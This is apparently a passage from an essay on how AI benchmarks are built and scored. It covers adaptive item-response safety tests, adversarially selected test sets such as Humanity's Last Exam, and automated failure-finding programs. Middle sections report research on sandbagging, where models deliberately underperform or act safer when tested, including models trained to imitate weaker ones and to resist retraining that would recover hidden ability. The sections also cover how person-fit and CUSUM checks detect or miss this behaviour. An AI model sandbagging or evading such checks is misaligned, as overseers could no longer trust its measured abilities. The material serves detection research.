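On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones, so the saving only shows that the benchmark is longer than it needs to be for ranking these models. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection failed. Random items reached 0.90 after about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Random items scored with the same ability formula also reached 0.97, so the scoring can't be to blame. The calibration is a more likely cause. With ten of the 29 models set aside, only 19 remained to estimate two numbers for each of 11,435 items, and some items will have looked highly discriminating by luck. A fixed set drawn equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.91, which suggests that unrestricted selection also concentrated on too narrow a range of items.

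A shorter test saves little money when a full run is already cheap. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run 29 models through both SafetyBench and WMDP. Short tests are worth more when people grade the responses or when developers repeat the test after every change to a model.

### Differences near the ceiling

On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts. Their ability estimates still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues consider this finer separation of models one of the method's main benefits.

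Some of the spread comes from the scale itself. Suppose, to simplify, that all 1,000 items had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty b, and ignore the prior. Ability would then be

θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of safe responses. A model with 43 unsafe responses and a model with only one would be 3.8 apart. One more unsafe response would lower the weaker model's ability by 0.02 and the stronger model's by 0.69. The standard errors would be about 0.16 and 1.0.

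The separation between the bottom and top of this group is real, and the ordinary score also shows it, at 0.957 against 0.999. The order among models with one, two or three unsafe responses is less certain. It rests on one or two items, and a single error by the language model that grades the responses could reverse it. Real items also differ in discrimination, which can concentrate the weight further. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, note that adaptive tests usually treat item values as exact. Random calibration error then makes the reported standard errors too small, and large errors hurt accuracy most at extreme abilities, where the safest models are.

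### More than one kind of safety

Giving each model a single ability score also treats safety as a single trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using 192 chat models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They estimated ability separately for each benchmark, so a model with complete results had eight scores. Then, using 134 of the models, they looked for latent factors, a smaller number of underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among the eight scores.

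One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named each factor based on the benchmarks associated with it. The first, refusal strictness, groups HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which contain harmful requests, and places OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores by answering them. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. It groups TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. The third, contextual harm, groups AdvBench (harmful requests) with Health-ORSC (health questions).

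The evidence for this third factor is weaker. Some statistical criteria favour two factors, and the researchers treat only "at least two" as firmly established. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only ones of the eight benchmarks graded by searching responses for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method.

A plain average over the eight benchmarks credits a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the two partly cancel. When the team reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, the rank correlation between 25 random items and the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items produced. The reversed average is more consistent, but it also counts needless refusals in a model's favour, so a developer who wants a model to be both safe and useful would do better to report the two scores separately.

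### Scores from a few percent of the questions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then held out a quarter of the models and tried to predict full scores from three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor, which use under 2% of the suite. Compared with random items, these tests reduced prediction error by about a quarter for refusal strictness (0.047 against 0.062), by less for truthfulness (0.041 against 0.048), and hardly at all for contextual harm (0.065 against 0.067).

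About ten adaptive items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmarks. The advantage shrank quickly, and with 50 items, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for the average of all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed, where random sampling needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones and a fixed set lost its advantage over random items beyond 50.

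The HarmBench result appears to conflict with the one from Spagliardi and colleagues, who found no benefit from selection on that benchmark. However, one team measured the error in the predicted score, while the other measured the order of the models. They also tested different models, and 19 of the 77 in the earlier work scored at least 0.95 on HarmBench, which leaves less variation in scores for any selection method to use.

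The larger study also shows how unstable item estimates can be. The team split the models into halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates back raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Each half had up to 96 models, several times the number used to calibrate SafetyBench.

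### Answer patterns that do not fit the ability

An item response model predicts which items a system should pass as well as how many. Person-fit statistics, which psychologists developed to detect cheating and careless answering, compare the actual pattern with the predicted one. The usual statistic starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

l = Σ [uᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − uᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

where uᵢ is 1 or 0 and Pᵢ is the predicted chance of a 1 at the estimated ability. It then subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation:

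l_z = (l − E[l]) / √Var[l]

A large negative value means that the pattern is improbable for a system of that ability.

On a test of six items with equal discrimination, three easy (P = 0.9) and three hard (P = 0.1), a model that passes only the easy items has an l_z of 0.8. A model that passes two easy items and one hard one has the same number of right answers and the same ability estimate, but its l_z is −1.9.

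Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it is being tested. They gave models 196 HarmBench items and instructed them to be as cautious as possible during the evaluation, some on every item, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The instructions raised the safety scores, so the experiment imitates a model that behaves more safely when tested than it otherwise would. It does not directly test whether the method detects hidden abilities.

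The auditor flagged any run whose l_z fell below that of 90% of ordinary models. This caught 28 of 31 runs with caution in one category and 29 of 30 with a trigger phrase. It caught only 11 of 31 runs in which the model was cautious everywhere, because uniform caution produces a consistent pattern that looks like a naturally stricter model. A 40-item test of whether the model's ability had changed from its earlier value caught 84% of these uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each of the three kinds of run.

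These rates depend on accepting a 10% false alarm rate for the person-fit check. If one model in a hundred were sandbagging, and a check flagged 90% of sandbaggers and 10% of honest models, eleven of every twelve flagged models would be honest. Using both checks can only add false alarms.

The same records can reveal that a company has replaced or altered the model behind an online service. A 40-item ability test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The researchers compared individual answers for the remaining 41 pairs, and each pair disagreed on at least 284 items. In a trial on 16 services, matching answers to 500 items against stored answers identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over two months, whereas resampling alone would change 2.0%.

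### Models that fail on purpose

An adaptive test makes it easier for a model to hide a dangerous ability by lowering its score. In the four-item example from the previous section, a wrong answer to the first question moves the estimate to −0.42, and the test then gives the easiest item. A right answer to that item raises the estimate only to about −0.27, while two right answers from the start would have raised it to 1.11.

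A longer test corrects some of the error, but slowly. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes can cause able students' ability to be considerably underestimated even after 45 items. Lucky early guesses by weak students cause much less error. A scoring model with a guessing parameter, like the one in ATLAS, does not account for strong students who slip, so a wrong answer to an easy item counts as very strong evidence of low ability. Adding a parameter for slips, together with a weaker prior, reduced the error.

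The standard person-fit statistic, l, stops working as a check in an adaptive test. If every item has P = 0.5, l equals the number of items times ln 0.5 whatever the answers are, so its variance is zero. Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, made this point and proposed comparing the share of right answers with the intended 50%. Real adaptive tests don't hit 0.5 exactly, but *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT* (Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop, 2006) also starts from the finding that the usual distributions of person-fit statistics do not apply to them. The detection rates from HarmBench come from fixed sets of items, so they do not carry over to an adaptive version.

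Running sums offer a way around this. van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, describe the procedure. After each item, the program takes the difference between the actual and the expected score, Tₖ, and updates two totals:

C⁺ₖ = max(0, C⁺ₖ₋₁ + Tₖ) and C⁻ₖ = min(0, C⁻ₖ₋₁ + Tₖ)

A long run of unexpectedly good answers pushes the upper CUSUM total past its limit, and a long run of unexpectedly bad ones pushes the lower total past its own. *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop, 2001) reported better detection with these totals than with other statistics. They would probably catch a model that deliberately failed the first ten questions and then answered honestly, but they would not catch one that kept answering like a consistently weaker model.

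Another check looks for scores below chance. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing should get about a quarter of the answers right, so a much lower score means it recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which defeats the check.

A model can be trained to imitate weakness convincingly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built sandbagging models and a second team tried to find them among harmless ones. One model had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, and the second team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Unable to train the models, the second team classified only one of five correctly.

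Further training was better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore full performance in the sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, by as much as ten percentage points on a science test, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports similar recovery without training, by changing a model's internal activity to resemble its activity when answering honestly.

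These models had learned to underperform from their makers, which may make the behaviour easier to undo than if it had arisen on its own. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models that successfully resisted recovery by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined worked examples with reinforcement learning and recovered most of the hidden performance, provided the model could not distinguish training from normal use. When it could, recovery on mathematics fell from 88% to 36%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...*

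### Prompts written in advance

Even an honest model's safety score measures its responses to a particular list of prompts. Each item's difficulty estimate applies to its exact wording, so a reworded request is a new item with no estimate. The Anthropic Red Team dialogues date from 2022, so a model that responds safely to 999 of the 1,000 has resisted attacks that people devised against much older systems.

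Some evidence suggests that the rankings extend beyond plain requests. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether refusals survive changes of style, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it belongs to the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But AHB's prompts were also written in advance. An adaptive safety test only chooses which stored prompt to send next. It can rank models on known prompts efficiently, but it doesn't measure how well the top-ranked model would resist an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request.

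## Questions kept because a model failed them, from Adversarial NLI to Humanity's Last Exam

In adversarial selection, a tester writes new items against a current model and keeps only the ones it gets wrong. The resulting test is hard for that model by construction, which makes the scores difficult to interpret.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a passage and a statement, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The best models already scored about 90% on the standard benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI, but they could do much of this without understanding the passage. A model that saw only the hypothesis got about 71% of SNLI right, compared with about a third from guessing. People asked to write false statements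 seem to fall into habits, such as using more negation, that a model can learn.

### Writers against a model

Each writer, a paid online worker, received a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The writer immediately saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, two other workers labelled the example independently of the writer, and a third broke any tie. Writers earned a bonus for each model error that these workers confirmed.

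One passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The writer needed a false statement and wrote that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The model classified the statement as definitely correct. Two of the three verifiers agreed with the writer, and the other thought the passage left the matter open.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had writers attack that one. The models in the table are BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. In rounds 2 and 3, the program chose randomly among several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

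| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the writers faced | BERT-Large | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with more training data |
| Apparent errors, share of all examples | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed errors, share of all examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Median time per confirmed error | 125 seconds | 189 seconds | 157 seconds |

Round 3 added news, fiction, speeches and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages of the first two rounds. The confirmed error rate on Wikipedia passages alone kept falling, to 6.9%.

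Verification removed 38% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3, because the verifiers did not confirm them. A better model makes fewer real mistakes, so bad examples make up a larger share of its apparent errors. The verifiers seem to have caught most of the bad examples, since an expert who later read 500 examples from each round found problems with only 3% to 4%.

Each round's test set (A1, A2 or A3) contains only confirmed model errors. The next table gives accuracy on all three, with SNLI for comparison. "Ordinary data" means the SNLI and MultiNLI training sets. The last three models in the table were trained on ordinary data, the examples from all three rounds, and FEVER, a set of claims paired with evidence.

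| Model and training data | A1 | A2 | A3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data (faced the writers in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (faced them in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 2 (faced them in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa, everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
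| BERT, everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| XLNet, everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |

BERT's score of zero on A1 is uninformative because the set contains only items that BERT got wrong. RoBERTa solved 47.6% of those items, even though the two models' scores on SNLI differ by only 1.3 points.

Training on each round's examples raised accuracy on that round's test set, for instance from 19.3% to 44.3% on A2. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence of growing robustness, but their own check with hidden passages gives some reason to doubt it. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but never given the passages scored 46.3% on A2 and 42.8% on A3, within about three points of the model that had them. Without the adversarial training data, the same kind of passage-free model had scored 29.4% and 32.2%. Much of the improvement on the later rounds could therefore come from learning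 how writers phrase things when trying to trick a model. If so, many writers share these habits, because accuracy was only slightly lower on test items from people whose work never appeared in the training data.

### Dynabench

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into an open web platform with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, judging the sentiment of a sentence, and detecting hate speech. They wanted to keep updating the benchmark with new rounds against the best current models. Their main result is the validated error rate, the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples people tried. It was 33% for NLI, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech.

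These rates depend on the writers as much as on the models, because a skilled or patient writer finds more errors. The interfaces also differed between tasks. Kiela and colleagues therefore warn against comparing one task with another. The NLI figure may describe only the new fourth round, since it is far above the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues had reported across their three rounds, which supplied nearly all of the 170,294 NLI examples.

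The Dynabench paper answers several objections, some more convincingly than others. Models might lose the ability to handle older weaknesses if writers concentrate on the newest one, so the researchers recommend testing on every past round and on good static benchmarks too. They suggest having people write against a mixture of model designs to reduce dependence on a single model, but concede that nothing can guarantee fairness to models that don't exist yet. They also offer some evidence on how to make the writing less artificial. In the sentiment task, people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than people who started from nothing.

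The hate speech task is the best sign that the cycle can improve models. Trained analysts worked through four rounds, often making small edits to a message that reversed its correct label. The models' error rate fell from round to round, and the last model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

Cost is a harder problem. A verified example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and close to $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, and the price rises as models improve and more attempts to fool them fail. This is one reason other researchers have automated question writing.

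### Selection by machine

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of everyday common sense, already used machines both to write and to select wrong answers. It is built from pairs of consecutive video captions. The system being tested reads the first caption and the start of the second, then picks the right ending from four. The right ending usually comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

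For each caption, the language model wrote 1,023 endings. A group of simple classifiers, which relied mainly on style, then learned from 80% of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, the program took out wrong endings that the classifiers identified easily and put in ones they scored as more plausible. It repeated this with new splits of the data until the classifiers did little better than chance. Finally, workers threw out generated endings that were gibberish or better than the real one. The 113,000 questions cost about 20 cents each.

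When SWAG came out in August 2018, the best model scored 59.2% and a panel of five people scored 88%. BERT came out about two months later and scored over 86%.

A follow-up paper, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), investigated how BERT had done it by training and testing it on damaged versions of SWAG. When the first caption and the start of the second were removed, leaving only the four endings, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%. Shuffling the words of each ending lowered accuracy by less than ten points. With both changes, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on the intact questions. Most of the time, then, BERT could distinguish the machine-written endings from the real one without the context.

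The simple classifiers had removed only the giveaways they could detect. The researchers tried BERT as the filter instead, but its accuracy on SWAG's old endings never fell below about 75%, because the language model that generated them didn't write enough like a person. When GPT, a newer OpenAI model, generated the endings, filtering brought BERT's accuracy close to chance.

HellaSwag combined the two newer models, added passages from the how-to site WikiHow, and had people check the endings over several rounds. People answered 95.6% of its 70,000 questions correctly, and BERT-Large answered 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues estimated from the trend in earlier models that reaching human accuracy without better algorithms would take a billion hours of GPU time, or more than 100,000 years on one GPU. Less than four years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

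### Different mistakes and fewer mistakes

A hard test needs fewer items than an easy one to detect the same proportional drop in errors. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a few thousand items are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. Dropping the easy items would therefore seem to be an efficient way to reduce the number needed.

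They object that selecting questions by one model's failures rewards other models for failing on different questions. Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and the testers keep the 100 it failed, so A scores 0% on the new benchmark. Model B also made 100 errors on the original items, but they are unrelated to A's, so it scores about 90%. Model C is clearly better, with only 50 errors on the original items, but A failed all 50 of those too, so C scores 50%. A developer could therefore raise its model's rank by avoiding the training data that A's developers used, without making the model any better.

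Bowman and Dahl also argue that selection removes whole skills from the test. If the selecting model handles negation well, few items about negation survive, so a later model that handles it badly can still score well. They prefer larger, better-checked static benchmarks, with occasional contests that measure how hard it is to find valid failures for each of several systems.

The Adversarial NLI results show a mild case of this reversal. When trained only on ordinary data, RoBERTa does better than BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI but worse on A2 and A3, the sets that writers designed to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which no writer tried to fool, does best on A2 and A3 when trained on all the data.

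In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the problem on a larger scale using AFLite, a program that filters existing benchmarks. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of a chosen model's internal representations of the items. It removes the items that the classifiers usually get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The researchers filtered four benchmarks with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on every filtered version.

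Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly all models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. The models' ranking also changed, often drastically, depending on which model did the filtering. Scores fell most for a model that shared its pretraining with the filter.

Some of this reshuffling may be noise. With all 18 models scoring between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that items that leave every model guessing would produce similar results. On the two common-sense benchmarks, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to use the filtered set to compare models.

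HellaSwag is a partial exception. BERT-Large was used for the filtering and was still the best of the models tested. But the filtering replaced wrong endings within each question instead of discarding the questions BERT got right, so every topic stayed in the test. BERT also had a wide lead over the other models to begin with.

Phang and colleagues also found that AFLite kept an unusually large share of the items on which human annotators had disagreed, a result that is harder to dismiss as noise. Annotators may disagree because an item is ambiguous rather than because its official label is wrong, and Bowman and Dahl cite an estimate that 20% of items in several NLI datasets are truly ambiguous. Either way, comparisons between models then depend more on the items whose labels are least certain.

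### Training on the failures

Adversarial examples can also serve as training data, and how well they work for training helps show whether they capture something general about the task. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the normal way or to trick a live model, so that differences between the workers could not explain differences in the data. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. This suggests that questions that trick a model are a skewed sample of the task.

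Mixing the two kinds of data seems to avoid the loss. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI stayed about the same when they added their adversarial examples to the ordinary ones.

The number of rounds may matter too, because one to three might fix only a few weaknesses and leave the data unbalanced, whereas many could eventually cover most of the task. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace et al., 2021) tested this with 20 small rounds of NLI writing, all about the same few passages. Some writers worked against a model that improved after every round, some against a model that never changed, and some without a model. On an expert-written test set, models trained on the examples written against the improving model made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the non-adversarial examples.

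The two results are compatible because the second study tested its models on the same passages the writers had used. It shows that persistent searching can cover a small area well. Whether the same would happen across a whole language task is an open question, and covering one that densely would be very expensive.

### How selection concentrates wrong answer keys

AFLite tends to keep disputed items because models are marked wrong more often on items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items (5%) have wrong keys. A model that answers 90% of the 950 sound items correctly will fail 95 of them. If it gives the true answer to the other 50, the grader will mark all 50 wrong. If the testers keep only the model's failures, they have 145 items, of which 50, or 34%, have wrong keys.

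In general, if w is the share of wrong keys in the original items and p is the model's accuracy on sound ones, the share of wrong keys after selection is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p))

The better the model, the worse the contamination:

| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items failed | Faulty items kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

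Assuming that the model knows the true answer to every faulty item makes little difference, because a model that answers incorrectly will still be marked wrong unless its answer happens to match the faulty key.

Wrong answer keys also lower the highest score a good system can get. On the 145 items, a system that always gave the true answer would score 66%, and a system could score higher only by reproducing errors in the key. Developers who see scores level off near 66% might wrongly conclude that the remaining questions are extremely hard.

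The remedy is to check the items after selection. If reviewers caught four-fifths of the wrong answer keys and discarded no sound items, 10 of the remaining 105 items would be faulty, which is just under 10% and still about twice the original rate. Fluid Benchmarking, which relies on many models' answers rather than one model's failures, tends to avoid items with wrong answers marked as correct.

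### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known recent benchmark of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. It consists of expert-level academic questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, with short or multiple-choice answers. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected the questions.

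Before experts could submit a question, the website tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. The first release had 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* lists 2,700, and the final set has 2,500.

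Some of the later removals again filtered out questions that models could answer. The organisers looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find online. Scale Labs reports that questions from a reserve pool replaced some of the deleted ones.

The answers in Humanity's Last Exam have drawn much criticism. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, argued in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public questions, and report about 18% in a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese company Alibaba, then systematically checked and revised the whole set.

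Even careful experts could produce an error rate of 15%. If every attempt with a wrong answer got past the models, and the human reviewers rejected good and bad questions at the same rate, an error rate of 3% among the original 70,000 attempts would be enough. The reviewers presumably rejected bad questions more often than good ones, which would mean the original rate was higher than 3%.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which usually means web search and the ability to run code. The table lists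 these scores with two earlier results: o1's score on the final set of 2,500 questions, as reported by Phan and colleagues, and the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a ranking that left out questions with images.

| Date | Score | Questions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.0% (o1) | Final set of 2,500 | No tools |
| April 2025 | 18.6% (best entry) | Text-only questions | Scale AI's ranking |
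| October 2026 | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | HLE-Diamond | Independent test |
| November 2026 | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Humanity's Last Exam | With tools |

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, Scale AI announced that current models could answer fewer than 10% of the expert questions. That figure was accurate for the questions in the set but a poor guide to how much the models knew, because questions were kept only if models failed them. A model that solved 95% of the questions the experts tried and a model that solved 20% would both score close to zero on those that remained. Phan and colleagues themselves describe the low scores as "partially by design".

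The o1 score of 8.0% is odder still, because o1 was one of the models used to screen the questions and had already failed every short-answer question in the set at least once. Its points must have come from multiple-choice questions and from short answers that it got right on a second try, since a model's answers vary from run to run. The screening record is arguably more informative than the score. Experts failed to stump the models in roughly four out of five attempts, although many of these attempts may have been drafts they later revised.

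The later scores are more informative because the newer models weren't used to select the questions. Some of the first gains probably came from models that failed different questions from the original group, as in the example of models A, B and C. An increase to 74.2% is far too large to explain that way, and it shows that current systems can answer most of the questions that the leading models of 2024 failed.

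It is harder to tell how much of the 66-point increase reflects greater ability. Tools raise scores, and most of the questions have been public since early 2025, so the answers may appear in both web searches and training data. Errors in the answer key, however, lower scores. If every disputed answer were wrong, a system that always gave the true answer would score about 85%, only 11 points more than Fable 5.2. A fairer measure of progress would compare old and new models on HLE-Diamond with the same tools, using as the baseline a 2024 model that played no part in screening the questions.

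## Programs that search for questions a model gets wrong

People wrote most of the questions in the previous section, and for Adversarial NLI each confirmed failure took a writer two or three minutes. A language model can do the same work. In the systems described here, a program has one model propose questions, puts them to the target system, and uses the results to decide what to ask next. This finds failures quickly and cheaply. However, the program usually supplies the answer key too, and if the key is wrong, a correct answer looks just like a newly found weakness.

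### Two early systems

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches for topics that a model does poorly on, rather than single questions. Given a broad subject such as history, GPT-4 proposes narrower topics and writes a small set of questions on each. The program tests the target model on these questions, and GPT-4 then uses the accuracy on each topic to propose new ones. GPT-4 might not know the answers to questions that are hard enough for a strong model, so it gets help that the target model doesn't. For factual questions it works from Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics it writes Python code to compute the answer.

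*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a program that looks for surprising successes as well as failures. A "scientist" model writes tasks as computer code, with instructions and a scoring rule, and tests a subject model on them. The same model can fill both roles. The program keeps a task only if the scientist model judges it interestingly different from the most similar tasks so far. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 tasks at about 10 cents each, and human reviewers considered 92.2% of them clear and valid.

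One of the failures the paper features is probably not a failure. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence ending in "lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the word already had a capital letter by the third step, so a literal search for "dog" would have found nothing to replace.

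### How ProbeLLM chooses its questions

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced ProbeLLM, a program that divides a fixed number of questions between looking for new weaknesses and following up known ones. The program starts from questions in an existing benchmark that the target model got wrong. Each becomes a starting point in two search trees, in which every new question branches off an earlier one. The "Macro" tree moves to new topics, and the "Micro" tree varies an earlier question, for example by swapping one name or property for another.

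To find a new topic, the program converts all the questions so far into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It groups nearby embeddings and shows the question writer the most central question from each group. The writer must choose a topic unlike any of theirs.

The program decides where to search next with a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. For each branch v below a point u, it calculates

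score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

where N counts the questions tried through that point and E counts the failures among them. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures. The second favours branches with few tries, and β sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the program has asked 10 questions in the Micro tree, with 6 failures, and 2 in the Macro tree, with 1 failure, and β is 0.5. Micro scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and Macro scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06, so the program takes its next question from the Macro tree. If the target answers correctly, Macro's score drops to 0.80 and the program returns to Micro. Within the chosen tree, the program uses the same rule to pick a branch at each level until it reaches a question with room for another variation.

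ProbeLLM asks only questions with a definite answer. The writer can search the web and run Python code to write the question and work out the reference answer. If its code fails, it can retry up to three times before the program discards the question. A language model then compares the target's answer with the reference.

The last stage groups individual errors into failure modes, meaning recurring mistakes with an apparent common cause. For each failure, GPT-5.2 describes how the answer differs from the reference, and the program embeds this description together with the question. Two failures can then be close together because of a similar mistake as well as a similar topic. A clustering algorithm finds the dense groups and leaves out isolated failures. Finally, a language model describes the weakness in each group, using a few typical failures and some from the group's edge, each paired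 with the most similar question that the target got right. The pairs help keep the description from becoming too broad.

### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on questions written by GPT-5.2. They took starting questions from MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE (language understanding) and MBPP (short Python programs), and asked each model 100 new questions per benchmark. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on SuperGLUE to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average.

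The next table compares ProbeLLM with two earlier methods. All three use GPT-5.2 to write questions for Llama-3.1-8B. AutoDetect sorts poor answers into topics and writes harder questions about each topic. PAIR keeps rewriting one question in response to Llama's answers.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
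| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with PAIR is loose. PAIR was built to get past safety training, and the version tested here stopped rewriting a question once the target gave an acceptable answer. The researchers also credit web search and Python for ProbeLLM's better questions, so the table doesn't show how much the tree search contributes.

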